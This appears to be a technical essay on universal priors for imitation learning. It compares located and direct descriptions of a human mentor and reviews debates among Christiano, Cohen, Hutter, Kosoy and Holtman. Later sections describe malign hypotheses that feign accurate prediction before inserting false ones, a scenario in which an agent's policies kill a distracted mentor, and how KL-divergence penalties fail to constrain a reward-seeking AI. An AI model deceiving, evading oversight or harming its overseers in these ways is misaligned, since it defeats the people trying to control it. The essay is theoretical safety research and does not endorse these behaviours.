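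### Which accidents matter

A complete list of random events would be extremely long. Radioactive potassium in an adult's body produces about 4,000 decays per second. Even at 1 bit each, listing them over 70 years would take about 9×10^12 bits, and hardly any of the decays would affect what the person does.

The located description can leave such events open. Its history bits then depend on the total probability of all the histories in which the address leads to a person with the mentor's policy:

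history bits = log2(1 / P(a person with this policy at this address)).

Two histories that differ only in when a potassium atom decayed both add to P, so the decay adds no bits to the description. This is also why coin tosses that left no trace in the automaton's pattern didn't lengthen its description.

A single very unlikely event also adds few bits. If the chance of life starting on a given planet were 10^(−1000), that would add only about 3,300 bits. Reaching billions of bits would take a great many accidents, each of which could easily have gone another way and left some mark on the mentor.

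Human evolution seems to have involved many random events. In an online discussion of the universal prior, one participant used this to object to the idea that a person can be described briefly by locating them in a model of the world. The participant argued that quantum randomness affected which mutations occurred, and asked why a short program should be able to pick out our branch of history.

The objector had seen an estimate of 10,000 bits and couldn't see how that would be enough. The reply was that this estimate was an upper limit on the extra penalty for the world program if the prior also counted running time, and was not meant to cover the history.

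### A lifetime of surprise

The answer also gave a way to put an upper bound on the history bits. A person has a rough sense of how surprising her observations have been over her whole life, and the total surprise seems to limit how many bits it takes to single out her experiences from everything else in our universe.

The argument is easier to check in symbols. Suppose that before each observation, the person gives probability q to what she is about to see. Her surprise is log2(1/q) bits. Over her whole life, this adds up to

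total surprise = Σ log2(1/q) = log2(1/Q),

where Q is the product of all the q's, and so the probability that her expectations gave to the entire sequence. A program with the laws and her address gives the same sequence some probability P. If P is at least as large as Q, the history bits for her observations can't exceed her total surprise. And if the program's probabilities are the true ones, P is very unlikely to be much smaller than Q. The chance that her expectations beat the program's by k bits or more is at most 2^(−k).

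This answers much of the objection about evolution. An ancient accident adds bits only if it shows up in something she observes, and only to the extent that she couldn't already have predicted it. A mutation in an extinct beetle adds none if it left no trace in her world, and seeing another pair of hands adds almost none once she has learned that people have ten fingers.

It doesn't cover what evolution put into her before she observed anything. A newborn's brain already has expectations that came from her genes, so the genome has to be added to the sum separately. The genome holds 6×10^9 bits, so all the accidents of evolution together should add no more than about that much, given that an organism with a genome of this size exists.

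It is also hard to say how many bits of surprise a person has had, because feeling surprised doesn't measure information. An old television showing static delivers millions of unpredictable bits per second, but after a few seconds nobody is surprised. The bound as derived covers everything that reaches the senses, including noise, so for a century it could be as high as 3×10^18 bits, which is too high to be useful.

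The bound is useful only if it covers just what the person takes in. A description of the mentor's policy can leave out the rest of the world as long as the rest doesn't change how the mentor acts. Adding the genome brings the bound to 3.6×10^10 bits, the same as the tighter upper bound on a direct description, because both count the information that went into the person. The bound therefore can't show which program is shorter.

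The bound also leaves out chance details of the brain's wiring, because the person never observes them. If they affect her policy, they could push the located description towards 10^14 bits, as they could the direct one. The reply then applied the bound to a scan of the person's brain, but a sufficiently detailed scan would show a lot of wiring that her experiences didn't determine. The argument would need some reason to think that this wiring is predictable or makes no difference.

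Earlier evidence about the world can reduce both the history bits and the length of a direct description. But the objector knew of no argument that a full description of one large human artifact must make the description of another short. That seems right for the details. A library can make it much easier to predict that the mentor speaks English, but it usually won't contain what her grandmother said to her in the kitchen.

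The bound is also of little use for small things, as the reply conceded with the example of *Finnegans Wake*. James Joyce's novel takes about 10 million bits as plain text. An upper bound of tens of billions of bits for a lifetime can't show that finding the book in the world takes fewer bits than copying it. It can't show this for the travel agency's 19-bit restaurant policy either.

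## Which of the two does a simplicity prior favour?

Suppose someone defines a person mathematically as the simplest program that reproduces her behaviour. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, this program will consist mostly of that description. The definition would be accurate, but anyone who examined it to learn what she values would find equations for the universe and her location in it, with no separate description of her.

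Christiano himself then used such a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), where he tried to write down a precise goal for an AI. The AI would adopt whatever values a modelled person would eventually decide on if she had access to enormous computing power. He claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, and he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

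The plan needs a model of the person. In one version she sits in a closed box, and the definition picks the simplest model consistent with everything that went in and came out. A commenter under *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that announced the plan, describes searching all possible models for one that explains scans of her brain. A program that computes the whole universe could pass either test. It would be hard to use in her place, because the plan puts her in front of an imaginary computer that the universe doesn't contain. Christiano hoped to rule out such programs by counting the computation they use as well as their simplicity. Whether this works depends on how strongly simplicity alone favours them.

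### The ratio of the weights

Both descriptions of a policy add to its weight. If the direct one has D bits and the located one has L, then

weight of located / weight of direct = 2^(−L) / 2^(−D) = 2^(D − L).

If the located description is 1 bit shorter than the direct one, it gets two thirds of their combined weight, and if it is 10 bits shorter, it gets 99.9%. Descriptions of a whole person probably run to billions of bits, so the two are very unlikely to be within a few bits of each other.

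If the two programs compute exactly the same policy, evidence can't change this ratio, because each new action multiplies both weights by the same probability. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a post about an agent that works for an operator in a sealed room, deals with a similar problem, comparing the intended model of the agent's surroundings with one based on the contents of the computer's memory. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. The design therefore has to give the second model less weight from the start, or make it run out of computing time.

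There are also many programs of each kind. A thousand equally long programs for the same policy together weigh about as much as one program 10 bits shorter. A wiring list has to number the brain's 86 billion neurons, and each order gives another program for the same policy. There are (8.6×10^10)! orders, which has the same effect as shortening the program by about 3×10^12 bits.

But a better program would save those bits anyway by fixing one order. Leonid Levin proved that something like this always happens for finite strings. If all the programs that print a string have a total weight of 2^(−k), at least one of them is only k bits long, up to a constant. So comparing the shortest program of each kind is a reasonable guide, even though a policy isn't a finite string.

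The lengths also depend on the universal computer. A built-in physics simulator shortens the located description, and a built-in model of a human mind shortens the direct one. An agent that only predicts eventually recovers from a bad choice of computer, because it keeps receiving data whatever it believes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that this isn't true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all programs by length and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct its prior, so the initial bias stays indefinitely, and a bad prior can make it malfunction seriously. Extra exploration helps. A mentor's answers also provide new data, but only if the prior leaves the agent unsure enough to ask.

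### How far apart the lengths can be

Neither description can be shorter than the shortest program for the mentor's policy. If that program has 10^10 bits, a program that starts from the laws of physics also has at least 10^10 bits, however simple the laws are. The located description can therefore be shorter than the best direct description only if the direct one is longer than this minimum, and then by at most the difference.

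Call the located description's fixed costs F. They include the laws, the constants, the address and the bridge rule, and probably come to less than a million bits. The rest is history bits, H, so

lead of the located description = D − F − H.

If D is 3.6×10^10 bits, the tighter upper bound from the genome and a century of input, then with no history bits the located description is shorter by nearly that much. If H is half of D, it is still shorter by about 1.8×10^10 bits. If H equals D, it is longer by F.

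Could H be much larger than D? Almost certainly not, if the program contains the true laws. Let P(π) be the probability that those laws produce a person with policy π at a given address, counting policies as the same if they agree within some tolerance. Then H = log2(1/P(π)). Averaging the ratio 2^(−D(π)) / P(π) over all the people the laws might produce gives

Σ P(π) × 2^(−D(π)) / P(π) = Σ 2^(−D(π)) ≤ 1,

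because the prior's weights add up to at most 1. A quantity that averages at most 1 can exceed 2^k with a probability of at most 2^(−k). So the chance that H exceeds D by 20 bits or more is about one in a million at most. If someone chooses the address after seeing how the world turned out, the margin grows by about the length of the address.

For a whole person, then, the located description could be up to roughly a million bits longer than the direct one, or billions of bits shorter. Being a million bits longer would still leave it with a negligible share of the prior's weight. The prior favours the located description only if the best direct description of a person contains more than about a million bits that the laws of physics would have supplied.

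Running evolution probably saves at least a million bits over describing the genome directly. A program that runs evolution reproduces every regularity that natural selection produced in the genome, including those that nobody could state as a rule, which a direct description has to spell out. The genome takes up to 6×10^9 bits, so a million bits is one part in 6,000 of it, and it would be surprising if selection left so little order of this kind. A direct description could recover part of the saving by including a simplified model of selection. Nobody has measured the saving or how much of it such a model would recover.

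Christiano leaned the same way in the online discussion about lifetime surprise. He suspected that drawing from everything in our universe supplies most of the universal prior's weight on a scan of someone's brain, but he wasn't sure. For something as small as the restaurant policy, the direct description is shorter by thousands of bits, because the laws of physics alone take at least 16,000 bits to describe.

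### Bits in the program or bits in the errors

A program can learn to predict the mentor's actions without containing a description of her. It could contain the laws of physics and a rule for finding people at keyboards, but not specify which person is the mentor. Before each action, it would go through all the people the laws could produce, weight each one by how well they fit the record so far, and average their next actions. This program would fit in about a million bits.

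Its first predictions would be poor because the average would include creatures with keyboards on other planets. It would learn about the accidents of human evolution from some of its early errors. Later errors would narrow the average to people who speak her language, and then to people like her.

There is a limit to how much these errors add up to. Let B be the number of bits it takes to single out the mentor among all these people, so that the sampler starts by giving her a probability of 2^(−B). Because she is part of the average,

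sampler's probability for the record ≥ 2^(−B) × mentor's own probability for the record.

Taking logarithms shows that the sampler's total surprise is at most B bits more than that of a program that contains her. The sampler's extra error is therefore no larger than the full program's extra length, which is B bits.

The restaurant form shows how this happens. Take one of its twelve blanks, and suppose the mentor always says yes. A program that leaves the blank open starts with equal weights on the three possible values, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it gives the first yes a probability of 2/3. A program with the blank filled in gives it a probability of 1. The open program is therefore 0.58 bits more surprised. After n yeses in a row, the difference is

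log2(3 / (1 + (2/3)^n + (1/3)^n)).

That is 0.95 bits after two answers, 1.40 after five and 1.56 after ten. It never exceeds log2(3), or 1.58 bits, which is what filling in the blank would have taken. Twelve blanks take 19 bits either way.

The full program never overtakes the sampler, because the sampler starts with 2^B times as much weight and can lose a factor of at most 2^B. An agent with a universal prior could therefore come to predict its mentor almost perfectly even though the program that describes her in full never outweighs the sampler. The same is true of a direct description that has a general model of the human mind and leaves the personal details open.

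At first, programs much simpler than either have the most weight. On yes-or-no questions, a program that tosses a coin has a log loss of 1 bit per answer, so even a perfect predictor can gain only 1 bit per answer on it. A program that contains 16,000 bits of physics therefore needs at least about 16,000 answers to catch up. If the mentor types on a keyboard with 100 keys, a predictor can gain up to 6.6 bits per keystroke, so about 2,400 keystrokes might be enough. Until then, the agent will mostly use crude direct models, such as a count of how often the mentor says yes.

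The sampler doesn't provide realizability, however, because the policy it computes isn't the mentor's. After a thousand of her answers about restaurants, it may match her on restaurants. But if asked whether to report a colleague for fraud, it would give the average answer of everyone who might have given those restaurant answers, rather than hers. One could instead count each person in the average as a separate policy in the prior. The mentor's policy would then get 2^(−B) times the sampler's weight, the same as if a program had described her in full.

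Some people worry that a small mistake in simulating a brain would ruin the simulation. Christiano has replied that such sensitivity makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observation can rule it out. That seems right for details with large, frequent effects. But some details matter only in rare situations that may never appear in the record, in which case the agent can rely only on its prior for those details.

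### Counting the running time

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, so 14 billion years of physics count for nothing. It also can't be computed. Schmidhuber (2002) offered a computable alternative, the speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight. A common way to combine length and time is Levin complexity:

Levin complexity = length in bits + log2(running time in steps).

A program's weight is then 2^(−length) divided by its running time, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit of code.

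Levin complexity penalises long computations only mildly. One commenter under *formalizing value extrapolation* imagines replacing the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and recovering the scans by trying every possibility. The definition would still be exact, but an AI couldn't work out anything useful from it. Trying 2^256 possibilities is beyond any computer anyone could build, but it adds only 256 bits to the Levin complexity.

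A direct simulation that updates 10^14 synapses a thousand times a second for a century takes about 3.2×10^26 steps, which adds 88 bits. Updating every Planck-sized cell of the observable universe at every Planck time adds 817 bits. The difference of about 730 bits could double on a computer with a single memory tape, which can take the square of the time a computer with several tapes needs.

Christiano's upper limit of 10,000 bits applies to this extra penalty. He added that the penalty was probably small compared with the length of the program. Both points hold if physics works like a cellular automaton, with a few numbers in each cell.

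In quantum mechanics, by contrast, every combination of states has its own number, so n particles with two states each require 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A classical computer that updates them all needs at least 2^n steps, which adds n bits to the penalty. At that rate, 10,000 particles would use up the 10,000-bit bound. At 3.6×10^10 particles, fewer than the atoms in a typical bacterium, the penalty alone would match the tighter upper bound on a direct description of a person.

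| What the program computes | Steps | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| A brain for a century, synapse by synapse | 3.2×10^26 | 88 |
| 10^80 atoms since the big bang, in steps of 10^−15 seconds | 4.4×10^112 | 374 |
| The observable universe on the Planck grid | 7×10^245 | 817 |
| The most that Christiano's bound allows | About 10^3,010 | 10,000 |
| The exact quantum state of a bacterium, by brute force | At least 2^(10^11) | About 10^11 |

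So the bound fails badly for a program that computes the exact quantum state by brute force on a classical computer. Most experts expect that there is no faster way in general, but nobody has proved it.

A quantum computer would bring the penalty back down to around a thousand bits, because it can simulate quantum physics in a number of steps roughly proportional to the size and age of the world. Switching computers changes program lengths by at most a constant, but as far as anyone knows it can change running times exponentially. The choice of computer alone could therefore determine which description the prior favours.

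The bound might also hold on a classical computer, because the program may not need the exact state. Keyboards and brains seem to behave almost classically. A program could follow a single history atom by atom, toss a coin whenever a quantum event has a visible effect, and do the full quantum calculation only for small groups of atoms. Following the atoms adds 374 bits. If no group needs more than 1,000 two-state particles, the calculations add about 1,000 more. The code would be longer and its probabilities slightly off, but the penalty would stay well below 10,000 bits. If this approximation is accurate enough for modelling people, Christiano's bound is probably about right.

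A program that follows a single history needs a way to select it. It can list the H bits that specify the history, or it can run one history after another until it finds a match. The search takes about 2^H runs, which adds about H bits to the Levin complexity, since that measure includes the logarithm of running time. Leaving out the list therefore doesn't reduce the total.

The sampler does even worse because it has to search for people who fit the record, and the search takes longer when the record is more surprising. If it tries people one by one, s extra bits of surprise in the record multiply the number of tries by about 2^s. Those bits count twice, as errors and as running time, so by the time the sampler has made B/2 bits of extra errors, it no longer has an advantage over the program that contains the mentor. A better search would drop bad candidates early and concentrate on promising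 ones, but nobody knows how much time that would save when searching for a person.

A fixed time penalty only delays a slow model that predicts better. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the agent has a speed prior, so it begins with rough models of its surroundings and of the human, and needs evidence before it considers slow models. If a slow model has a 730-bit handicap and saves a hundredth of a bit per action, it catches up after 73,000 actions. With a handicap of 3.6×10^10 bits, it would need 3.6×10^12 actions, or more than 100,000 years at one action per second.

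### Limiting the memory

Christiano didn't expect the speed prior to help much against programs that simulate the universe, but he thought a limit on memory would rule them out. A limit excludes a program completely, while Levin complexity only adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length.

Suppose the memory limit is 10^20 bits. That is enough to store a full list of synapse strengths 200,000 times over, but far too little for a Planck grid with 8.5×10^184 cells. The program could save memory by recomputing old cells instead of storing them, but it would still have to keep track of its place in a calculation about 8×10^60 time steps deep. Quantum mechanics adds little to the memory needed, because a program can add up the contributions of all possible histories one at a time instead of storing 2^n numbers, though this takes exponentially long.

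A program could still get under the limit by simulating a smaller world. An office of 100 cubic metres, divided into cells a tenth of a millimetre wide, has only 10^14 cells. But a simulation that starts in the office last Monday has to start with the mentor in it, including everything in her brain that affects what she does, so the program would have to contain a direct description of her. The located description saves bits by letting the laws and a long history produce her, which takes much more memory. The Earth has a volume of about 10^27 cubic centimetres, so even one bit per cubic centimetre is ten million times too much.

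The limit also has to be high enough for the mentor's own policy, or realizability fails. If a person takes up to 10^15 bits and the Earth takes at least 10^27, that leaves a wide range of possible limits. But some simulations of a world that could produce the mentor might need less memory than these grids suggest. For example, a coarse model might store detail only where people are.

The designers of the agent in the sealed room also came to rely on memory. They first based their prior on the length of the program, then on the number of internal states of the machine that runs it. The safety argument in the version they published in 2020 rests on a "Space Requirements Assumption" about the memory that different models need, which they tested empirically. Christiano had said that the computationally simplest model of a closed box could plausibly be a physical model of the box, though he was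 less optimistic than he thought they were. If the box contained a person, such a model would amount to a direct description of her and the box's other contents.

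## Do the two models predict the same behaviour, and can the located one be taken over?

If a direct and a located description compute exactly the same policy, no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. For a real mentor, though, they usually compute slightly different policies. The direct description predicts what a mind like hers would answer, while the located one predicts what happens at a physical place, such as the wire from her keyboard. The two predictions agree as long as she is well, awake and at her desk.

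### When the mentor is ill, threatened, replaced or dead

Suppose someone walks into the mentor's office and threatens her. A direct description receives only the history that the agent has recorded, and the threat isn't in it, so it keeps giving the answers she would give if nobody were standing behind her. A located description computes the office too, so it can take the intruder into account. If it has worked out from the record what is going on, the two compare like this:

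| What happens | Direct description | Located description |
|---|---|---|
| She has a high fever | Her usual answer, unless the program also models her body | Her feverish answer |
| Someone threatens her | The answer she would give freely | The answer she gives under threat |
| A colleague takes over her keyboard | Her answer | The colleague's answer |
| She dies | Her answer | No answer |

The agent's learning rule favours whichever program better predicts what comes back from a query. That is the program in the right-hand column, although anyone who wants the mentor's judgement would prefer the one in the middle column. If the direct description gives silence a probability of 1 in 1,000, it loses about 10 bits on every unanswered query. A prior that counts running time might put it 730 bits ahead at the start, but it would lose that lead after 73 unanswered queries.

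A small patch could fix the program by having it compute her mind up to a certain step and return silence from then on. Naming one step out of a billion takes only 30 bits. Fevers, threats and stand-ins are harder to patch because each one needs its own exception.

In a 2021 comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman, who has written about safe planning in AI systems, imagined a case in which the agent itself kills the mentor. The agent considers 10 billion policies and weights them equally. One is the policy of the mentor, who makes paperclips. Each of the others pursues a different goal, using the same accurate model of the world. The mentor will smash the agent with a big hammer if it misbehaves, so the other policies do exactly what the mentor expects until the mentor is distracted. Then they all choose the same action, which kills the mentor.

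In one of Holtman's settings, the agent consults only 10,000 of the 10 billion policies. Since all 10 billion are tied, the mentor's own policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being among those consulted. If it isn't, the consulted policies agree, so the agent doesn't ask and the mentor dies.

After that the policies disagree, so the agent sends queries to a dead mentor and records each silence as a decision to do nothing. This gradually rules out every policy that would do anything else, and the agent ends up doing nothing forever. The theorem that the agent's behaviour approaches the mentor's still holds, but it implies that the mentor's policy was never about paperclips and was instead to get killed and then do nothing.

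Cohen, the paper's lead author, replied that a cautious enough setting makes it arbitrarily likely that the mentor's policy stays in the group. Holtman agreed that the killing doesn't happen if the agent consults all the policies. But in the theorem, the mentor's policy still means whatever comes back from the queries. The mentor will eventually die, so a direct description of a mind that always answers can't be the true policy in that sense, even if it is a better guide to what she would have wanted.

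### Questions that nobody asked her

The agent also needs predictions for the steps on which it acts alone. In the same discussion, Kosoy remarked that the mentor taking an action and the AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. A located description could be right on every step where the mentor answered and predict something other than what she would do on all the others, and no record of her answers would be evidence against it. A direct description would need an extra rule to distinguish the two kinds of step, but the located one already includes the difference, because the mentor's hands are on the keyboard only when she answers.

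For a step on which nobody asked the mentor, a located description must compute what she would have done if asked in order to give a useful answer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) discusses a similar problem for a program that uses a model of the Earth to choose its own actions. The modelled Earth includes the actions the program takes, but not those it only considers. To predict the results of another action, the program has to change the state of one particular computer in the model, and the model's physics doesn't determine how to make that change.

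A program can predict what the mentor would do by searching for worlds that match the history or by overwriting what she sees, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose the agent wants to know what she would do if a client wrote that he had been kidnapped. If scams outnumber kidnappings by a thousand to one, the search nearly always returns what she does about a scam, and in many of the worlds it finds, something else has already revealed the scam. If the program overwrites her screen instead, the client may be sitting across from her when the message appears, in which case she will conclude that the computer is broken.

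The two versions agree on every history that really happened, because putting in what she actually saw changes nothing. Her past answers therefore can't show which version is right, and the agent's choice between them depends on its prior, which separates them based on a few lines of code that have little to do with her. A direct description avoids this particular problem because its input is what she sees, and it only has to compute how she would respond to it.

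### Agents who know that someone reads their output

A located description computes a whole world, which may contain other intelligent agents. Some of them might work out that their world is a short program and that someone elsewhere may be using short programs to make predictions. They could then write the mentor's answers, one by one, at a place that a short locator picks out. A program that computed their world and read the answers from that place would predict the mentor as well as one that models the real mentor. If the agents plan to give wrong answers once an AI relies on them, the program is a malign hypothesis.

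*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (the Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior) uses a programming example to explain why a preference for short programs might lead to this. In the example, a long-winded version of Python still has the command *exec*, which runs a piece of text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write a long program in this version is to write it in ordinary Python and pass that to *exec*. If the long-winded version had security features that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass them. A program that relies on intelligent agents in a simple world might be short in the same roundabout way.

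Christiano raised a version of this worry in his 2011 post. Someone with far greater resources might be simulating both the person the definition is meant to pick out and the experiment that records her behaviour. They could then control the result by changing her surroundings without her noticing. The post also considered agents who realize that others are trying to define them this way and adjust their behaviour to influence the definition.

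He gave the full argument in a 2016 essay on the universal prior. It starts with a world that has very simple laws and runs for a very long time. Life appears somewhere, and agents with their own goals gradually take control of most of the world. They study their physics until they know its shortest description, and then look for the simplest ways of reading a string of bits out of their world, such as checking one particular cell at regular intervals. They also simulate other civilizations to learn who uses a universal prior for important decisions. They pick one of these users at random and write out the data this user is likely to see. If they picked the right one, their program gains weight with every correct prediction. Eventually they insert a false prediction that gets them something they want.

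Christiano thought this would take few bits. If only one such civilization in a thousand tried it, that would add 10 bits. He guessed that these agents might hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight among programs that do anything interesting, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. Cohen and Hutter note that he considers the argument possibly correct, rather than likely correct, for the AI systems people will build.

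The argument came up again in 2019 in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where Cohen offered prize money for good comments. The largest prize, $120, went to the computer engineer Wei Dai for pointing out that simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description. Dai compared this to a robot that is stranded on a planet without technology and has to reach another star. A program that listed the solution to every problem along the way would be extremely long. A general intelligence that wanted to get there, and solved each problem as it came up, might be much shorter. Similarly, it might take fewer bits to specify aliens who have a reason to invent a fast and accurate model of a human than to specify the model itself.

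Cohen replied that aliens who run a model of a human are slower than the model on its own, and his agent gave less weight to slow programs. He also expected a good approximation of physics to have a concise mathematical description, shorter than one that amounts to "whatever the inhabitants of this cellular automaton would come up with".

Christiano answered that the program could let the aliens write code in the computer's own language and then hand control to them. This would make the program hardly any longer, and their code would run at full speed. He agreed that only some universal computers allow this. On the others, the program would have to include the fast routines from the start, which would make it longer, as Cohen had argued.

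### Is the honest part shorter on its own?

Cohen's main objection in the 2021 discussion, which doesn't depend on speed, was that a malign model has to do more than an honest one. It has to compute the truth, since otherwise its errors would already have exposed it, and it also has to compute when and how to deviate from the truth. Removing the second part leaves an honest model, which ought to be simpler. His best estimate was therefore that the honest model needs fewer bits than the malign one.

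Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, as in his two-stage program for a human. One could reply that an honest model could compress the human in whatever way the aliens do. Christiano said that this step is the real difficulty. If an honest model can always match the aliens' compression, he said, the agent can just use the simplest model and needs no other protection. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on other protections in case it was wrong.

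Christiano thought it was clearly wrong for arbitrarily large models, because simple agents with goals would take over worlds with simple physics. He thought it was probably wrong for smaller models too, but wanted someone to look at that case more carefully. He also pointed out that if each model has a trillion bits, a gap of 100 bits is only one part in ten billion, but it gives the shorter model 2^100 times as much weight. Nobody can estimate the length of either model to ten digits, so a rough argument that one is simpler is weak evidence of which has more weight.

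Cohen then asked what follows if a malign model tends to end up with more weight than the true model, even when the data come from the true model. He argued that if the data came from that malign model, a second malign model should overtake it, then a third should overtake the second, and so on. Christiano didn't think this regress would start. The first malign model wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which lets it find the truth faster, and there is no reason to expect this to work twice.

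In their later essay, Cohen and Hutter start from a simpler point. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. They therefore want careful support for every step of a story that ends that way. Against Christiano's story, they compare three ways to explain a set of human actions:

- a model of how the Earth works, plus the place on Earth where the data come from;
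- a general account of important and exploitable places, plus which of them this is;
- a simple world whose agents pick out important and exploitable places, plus which one they picked.

They argue that the model with the agents is longer than the one that samples important places directly. Both models choose from the same list of places, but the model with the agents also has to produce agents who care about the scheme, are willing to spend resources on it, and don't mind that they can never check whether it worked.

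As a rough calculation, suppose that at 10^24 points in the history of the observable universe, someone uses a universal prior for an important decision. Picking one from a list of these points takes about 80 bits, while picking a place and time by coordinates takes 346, so the list saves 266 bits on the address. The mentor's history bits are the same in all three explanations, because the agents also have to pick out the right history. So the question is whether it takes fewer bits to define an important decision in code or to set up a world whose inhabitants will define it for themselves.

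Christiano found it implausible that the definition would be shorter. The agents don't need the program to contain a notion of importance, because they can write to whatever place is simplest to specify, such as the site of the highest-energy events in their world. He seems to be right, since nobody knows how to write code that recognizes an important decision, let alone in 266 bits.

The list also helps explain a disagreement about the locator. Cohen and Hutter say Christiano was wrong to treat the description length of the mentor's location as an opening for the agents, since the agents have to find the same location. Kosoy had taken the opposite view in 2021, writing that a malign hypothesis can shorten the bridge rule a lot because it explains why the AI is at a place worth attacking. Both views are partly right, since the agents do have to find the location but are choosing from a much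 shorter list.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the malign explanation were the simplest, we should conclude that in our own world, too, a demon has been feeding us our observations all our lives. Kosoy argued similarly in 2021 that we would then almost certainly be living in a malign simulation and have worse problems than AI. She later marked this as wrong. Christiano's objection to Kosoy's argument was that the simplest program that predicts well on a given computer will probably reason about which parts of reality are important. That is a fact about predicting well on that computer, and it doesn't mean that reality works that way.

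### Can the agents find the place where someone reads?

Cohen gave a separate reason to doubt the scheme in a 2021 reply to Christiano's essay. In the kind of computer he used to define the prior, the program writes its output to a tape that nothing inside the computed world can read. The inhabitants can learn everything about their own physics without learning anything about the output. His example has 80 output instructions with three options each, which makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. A place that looks special to the inhabitants is no more likely to affect the tape than any other.

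He added that agents who think they are being simulated have a good reason to behave normally. If their world is still running, its output must have matched someone's data so far. A deliberate error would probably end the simulation, and most of them would rather keep their world going.

Christiano answered that the agents don't need to know the output rule. They can write to many places at once and ignore all the rules they can't influence. The rule that reads the mentor's keyboard is itself very unusual, and the numbers in it alone take about 1,000 bits. If the agents control a place that a 100-bit rule picks out, they can use up to 900 bits to choose her record rather than someone else's, and the total will still be lower than for the keyboard rule.

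Cohen was right that no amount of intelligence lets the agents guess the rule better than its true probabilities allow. But they don't have to guess it. They only need the rules they can influence to have more total weight than the rules that read the mentor's wire, after subtracting the weight they use to choose her. It is less clear whether they would try. Christiano assumed that a civilization might devote a tiny fraction of its resources to the project, or take it up with a probability of 1%, which would add 7 bits. Cohen replied that agents with a small interest in something don't usually decide at random whether to act as if it were all they cared about.

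### Charging differently for physics and for bridge rules

Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that a short bridge rule is no longer an advantage. Her prior first draws the physics from the ordinary universal prior. It then picks a number n with probability proportional to n^(−1−α), for some small α, so that very large numbers remain fairly likely. To turn the output of the physics into observations, it builds a finite automaton (a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states) with n states and fills in its rules at random.

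Physics then has to be short to write down but can take very long to compute, while a bridge rule has to be easy to compute but can take many bits to write down. Because the prior allows many bits for bridge rules anyway, Kosoy expected a malign hypothesis to gain nothing from a short one.

Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with giant universes. A very short program can carry out every possible computation, one after another. If that program counts as the physics, the bridge rule can select whichever computation one wants, and the complexity seems to come free. Kosoy replied that it doesn't. To select one program of n bits, the automaton needs a particular set of about n states. The chance that a random automaton with m states contains that set is about

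m! / (m − n)! × m^(−2n) ≈ m^(−n).

Each of the n states has two arrows leading out of it, one for each symbol, and each arrow must point to the right one out of m states, which gives a factor of m^(−2n). There are about m^n ways to choose which states play which part, so the overall chance is about m^(−n). For n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000, this is about 2^(−20,000). Writing the 1,000-bit program in the ordinary way would give it a weight of 2^(−1,000), so hiding it in the bridge rule makes it far less likely.

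But the same formula applies to the honest bridge rule. If reading the mentor's keystrokes takes 1,000 states, an automaton with a million states contains the rule with the same probability of 2^(−20,000). A malign hypothesis that needs only ten states would lose about 200 bits. Smaller automata reduce both penalties, but the rule with fewer states remains far more probable. It isn't clear how the proposal avoids this problem. Kosoy presented it as a sketch and hoped to turn it into a theorem that two agents in the same universe, with roughly the same information, should end up with similar beliefs.

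Christiano had a more general doubt, because bridge rules are only one of the ways in which the universal prior is predictably bad. The choice of programming language is another. He worried that an attacker would find any gap the designers left. He preferred to make the AI at least as good at reasoning as any attacker inside its hypotheses. If an attacker notices that some decisions matter more than others, for example, the AI should notice too and be more careful with them.

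Kosoy was more optimistic and thought most gaps would not help an attacker. A biased prior favours attackers from worlds that fit its bias. Those attackers will tend to share the bias and target other worlds that fit it, which puts them at a disadvantage against the honest hypothesis about our world.

She also pointed out an attack that no change to the weights fully prevents. Running a program has physical side effects, and a malign hypothesis might act through those instead of through its predictions. The best defence she knew was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Cohen and Hutter later argued that side effects are an unlikely route for a goal-directed subroutine inside an imitator. Engineers design computers so that such effects don't matter, so the subroutine would never have observed its actions changing anything outside the computation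 and would have no reason to expect that they could.

### A hypothesis with little weight can still do harm

In all these arguments, the malign hypothesis has to gain enough weight to determine the agent's predictions, but it doesn't need that much if a second system optimizes against them. Developers often train an AI to earn reward while penalizing it for moving too far from a base policy. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which here is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode the AI's actions using the base policy's probabilities. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian model of a trusted person.

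A short calculation shows one way that such a limit can fail. Suppose the Bayesian model gives some hypothesis a weight of w. By the same argument that limited the extra errors of a program averaging over many possible mentors, an AI that simply acts out the hypothesis has a total divergence of at most

log2(1/w) bits,

no matter how long it continues. With a weight of 2^(−100), that is 100 bits. Over 10,000 actions it comes to a hundredth of a bit per action, so a limit on the average would hardly notice it. The hypothesis may have no chance of winning on the evidence, but an AI that searches for reward can still pick it out if acting that way pays.

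Cohen et al. also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that their results could matter in practice, although current systems are too weak to show exactly the failure the theory predicts. They propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda is similarly cautious, since it always gives an action the lowest probability that any of its leading policies gives it. If the mentor's true policy is one of them, a malign policy can't make the imitator more likely than the mentor to take an action. A malign policy can still differ from the others, and the imitator then has to ask the mentor.

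## How does the choice change the number of times the agent must ask?

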